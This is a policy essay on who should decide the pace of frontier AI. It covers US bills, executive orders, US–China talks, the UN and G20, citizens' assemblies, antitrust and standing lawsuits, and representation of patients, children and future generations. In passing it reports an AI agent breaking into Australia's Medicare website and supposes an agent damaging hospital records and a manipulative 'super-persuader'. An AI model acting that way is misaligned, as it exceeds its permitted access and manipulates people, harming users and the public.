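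Congress has moved slowly. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Senate proposals ranged from a "kill switch" to Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. By December, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

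In the meantime, the president's officials have been making the rules. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models. The National Security Agency selects those models through a classified process, and Stanger reports that the government will not publish the detailed framework. This secrecy makes it hard for Americans to judge the rules, even though they can vote against the president.

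Governments also depend on the companies for expertise. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress, and thinks it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. Lawmakers need expert advice, but they should get some of it from people who don't sell the technology.

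The largest gap in the US government's authority is that only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Australians had no vote on the rules for the OpenAI agent that broke into their Medicare website, and Kenyans will have no vote on whether Congress delays a model that could help them.

### Washington and Beijing

Almost all the leading developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between the two governments could cover them quickly. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the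 talks mentioned this. Without a text, neither the public nor other governments can check whether the two sides are keeping their word.

The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, and Chinese citizens can't vote their government out. A deal between great powers can still be fair to outsiders. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, and more than 100 other countries later joined them. The treaty limited the three powers themselves and reduced the fallout that reached everyone else. China and France refused to sign and saw the treaty as a way for the others to keep their lead.

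An American–Chinese agreement on AI would be easiest to justify if it placed similar limits on both countries' own frontier developers. It would be much harder to justify if the two countries kept their strongest models and stopped poorer countries from getting open ones.

### International bodies

Nearly every country has a seat at the United Nations. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the Delhi summit in February 2026 that the future of AI must not depend on "the whims of a few billionaires" (quoted in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*). But the General Assembly gives each country one vote whatever its population, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Most of the Assembly's decisions are also only recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

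The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024, but according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, it does not specifically address the risk of extinction.

On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He plans to pursue it when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The G20 includes India, Brazil and South Africa as well as the United States and China, so it would give far more people a voice than a deal between two presidents. The poorest countries don't have their own seats, although the African Union holds one on behalf of its 55 member countries. The compact is still only a proposal, and nothing Burnham has announced would let the G20 stop an AI launch.

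International bodies are also slow. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn note that a treaty can take years to negotiate and ratify, while superintelligence might transform the world much faster. They suggest that governments could either learn to make global decisions quickly or slow AI down enough for slower methods to work. A short slowdown could therefore give more people a say as well as making AI safer. Sick people would wait longer for any treatments AI might bring, so governments would have to use the extra time to hold the debate and the vote.

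### Votes and citizens' assemblies

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Its signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and politicians of both American parties. The first condition relies on people competent to judge safety, and the second gives everyone a say. Neither could replace the other, because scientists might agree that a system is safe when most people don't want it, or the public might want one that scientists think would kill them.

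The statement doesn't specify how to measure public support, in which countries, or how large a majority would be enough. It also requires public support for superintelligence but not for the ban. A patient who expects to die during the ban could reasonably ask that the ban require public support too.

Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for Daily Maverick, wants to put AI to a vote but admits he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". The wording would matter because the same voters could give opposite answers to "Should companies build AI that might kill everyone?" and "Should governments delay AI that might cure cancer?" A referendum would also need to offer a choice between specific plans, and most voters would have little time to study them.

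Citizens' assemblies give people that time. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry recruited 447 people through a text-message lottery, matched them to the population, and had them discuss how to deal with deepfake investment scams. Many initially wanted to force platforms to reveal how their algorithms work, but Stanger reports that support for this fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten backed making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. Within months the government had put their concerns into law.

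This is encouraging, but fraud is an easier subject. Nobody in Taiwan favoured the scams, whereas some members of an assembly on the pace of AI might be voting on their own survival. An assembly also has no power unless a government promises to act on its conclusions, and no government could make that promise for the whole world.

AI could undermine any vote. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe a possible "super-persuader", a system so good at argument that it could talk almost anyone into almost anything. They suggest that people's consent might then count only if they had an AI adviser of their own. Well before such a system exists, voters who ask a chatbot whether to slow AI will get their answer from a product whose maker has a stake in the result.

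### Who can go to court

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly welcomed it. The subscribers argue that a slower pace makes their subscriptions worth less.

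The plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. No court had certified a nationwide class by October 3, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

Fortune reports that the subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies govern its safety. The lawsuit is therefore partly about who has the standing to set the pace of AI, because the subscribers deny that competitors may set it among themselves.

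The subscribers have a useful precedent. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this and told the engineers to take the argument to Congress. But the subscribers must first prove that the AI companies made an agreement, and praising a rival's essay on the day it appears may not count as one.

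People who fear that AI will kill them would find it much harder to sue. American federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, a requirement called standing. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. An appeals court rejected their case in 2010, ruling that speculative fear of future harm is not an injury.

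The result was sensible because physicists had good reasons to think the collider was safe. Applied to AI, the same rule oddly lets a subscriber who has lost a few dollars go to court now, but probably bars someone who faces a 10% chance of being killed unless there is strong evidence that the danger is imminent.

In principle, third parties can sue once AI has harmed them. If an agent damaged a hospital's records and a patient died, her family could sue the developer for negligence. They would usually have to prove that the developer had failed to take reasonable care and that this led to her death, and the developer could reply that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The draft SAFE AI Act, one of the bills that Hashim and colleagues describe, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help the patient's family, but not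 people who are in danger and not yet hurt.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest compensating people for the risk itself, particularly when the victims would be dead or the culprit unable to pay. Full compensation for a risk of extinction would be impossible. Even if a life is valued at $2 million, far less than American agencies assume, compensating 8.3 billion people for a 1% risk of death would cost $166 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Bostrom and his coauthors ask only that people exposed to the risk receive a reasonable share of the benefits. They also warn that charging innovators for the risks they create, without crediting them for the good they do, could worsen their incentives.

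### Whether states must already act

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by three law professors in Hong Kong, argues that governments may not leave AI to the companies. The paper starts from the precautionary principle, most familiar from environmental law, which holds that when an activity might do serious and irreversible harm, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay preventive measures. It argues that this has become a general principle of international law and covers any threat to humanity's existence. Combined with the duty to protect people's right to life, the principle would oblige states to regulate AI now, while experts still disagree about the danger.

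The argument gained some support in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice advised that states must take care to prevent serious harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. But the legal status of the precautionary principle is still disputed. In a 1998 case about beef from hormone-treated cattle, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether it was a general principle of law. The United States has long denied that it is, and no court could force the United States or China to obey a ruling.

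Even if the argument is right, a duty to regulate doesn't require a ban. A government might meet it with strict testing before release, which would harm patients far less than an open-ended halt. The argument is valuable mainly because it shows that inaction also needs to be justified. A government that does nothing can't claim to have stayed neutral, because it has left a decision about its citizens' lives to somebody else.

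### People who can't be in the room

A fair vote would still leave the gravely ill with little influence. In a random assembly of 447 people, only three or four would be in the last year of life. Regulators can reserve places for patients instead. The European Medicines Agency's committee on drugs for rare diseases has included patients as voting members since 2000. Critics point out that many patient groups take money from drug companies, and that the sickest patients can seldom attend meetings. The split among AIDS activists also shows that no single patient can speak for all patients. Choosing several patients by lottery and letting them take part from home or hospital would help with each of these problems.

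The Global Fund, which pays for much of the treatment of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in poor countries, may be the best precedent for giving the global poor a say. Donors have ten votes on its board, and the other ten belong to recipient countries, charities and people affected by the diseases. A decision needs two-thirds of each group, so the rich can't outvote the poor. But either group can block the other, which brings back the problem of vetoes. The arrangement also probably couldn't be copied for AI. Donors joined the Global Fund because they wanted to help, while a company can launch a frontier model without anyone else's vote.

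Nearly three in ten people alive are under 18, and hardly any of them can vote. In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny suggested letting parents cast extra votes for their children. That would shift power towards people who are likely to think about the next 60 years, although parents could use the extra votes for their own interests. Children can also go to court. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court upheld complaints by young people that a climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to later years, when it would restrict their freedom. An advocate for children would have a harder job with AI, because a child with leukaemia may need faster development to get a cure in time, even if slower development would be safer for her healthy classmates.

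Future people can't vote, sue or sit on a committee, so someone alive has to speak for them. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions. Israel created a similar post in 2001, with the right to examine bills and ask for more time to assess them, but parliament let it lapse after the first term, partly because members resented the interference. Future people can't correct such an official, who may attribute personal opinions to them. And if they had one vote each, they would outnumber the living in every decision. It would be safer to give their representative the power to demand a public answer, or to delay a launch for a fixed number of weeks. Some patients could die because of a delay of even a few weeks, so the commissioner should have to explain each delay to patients too.
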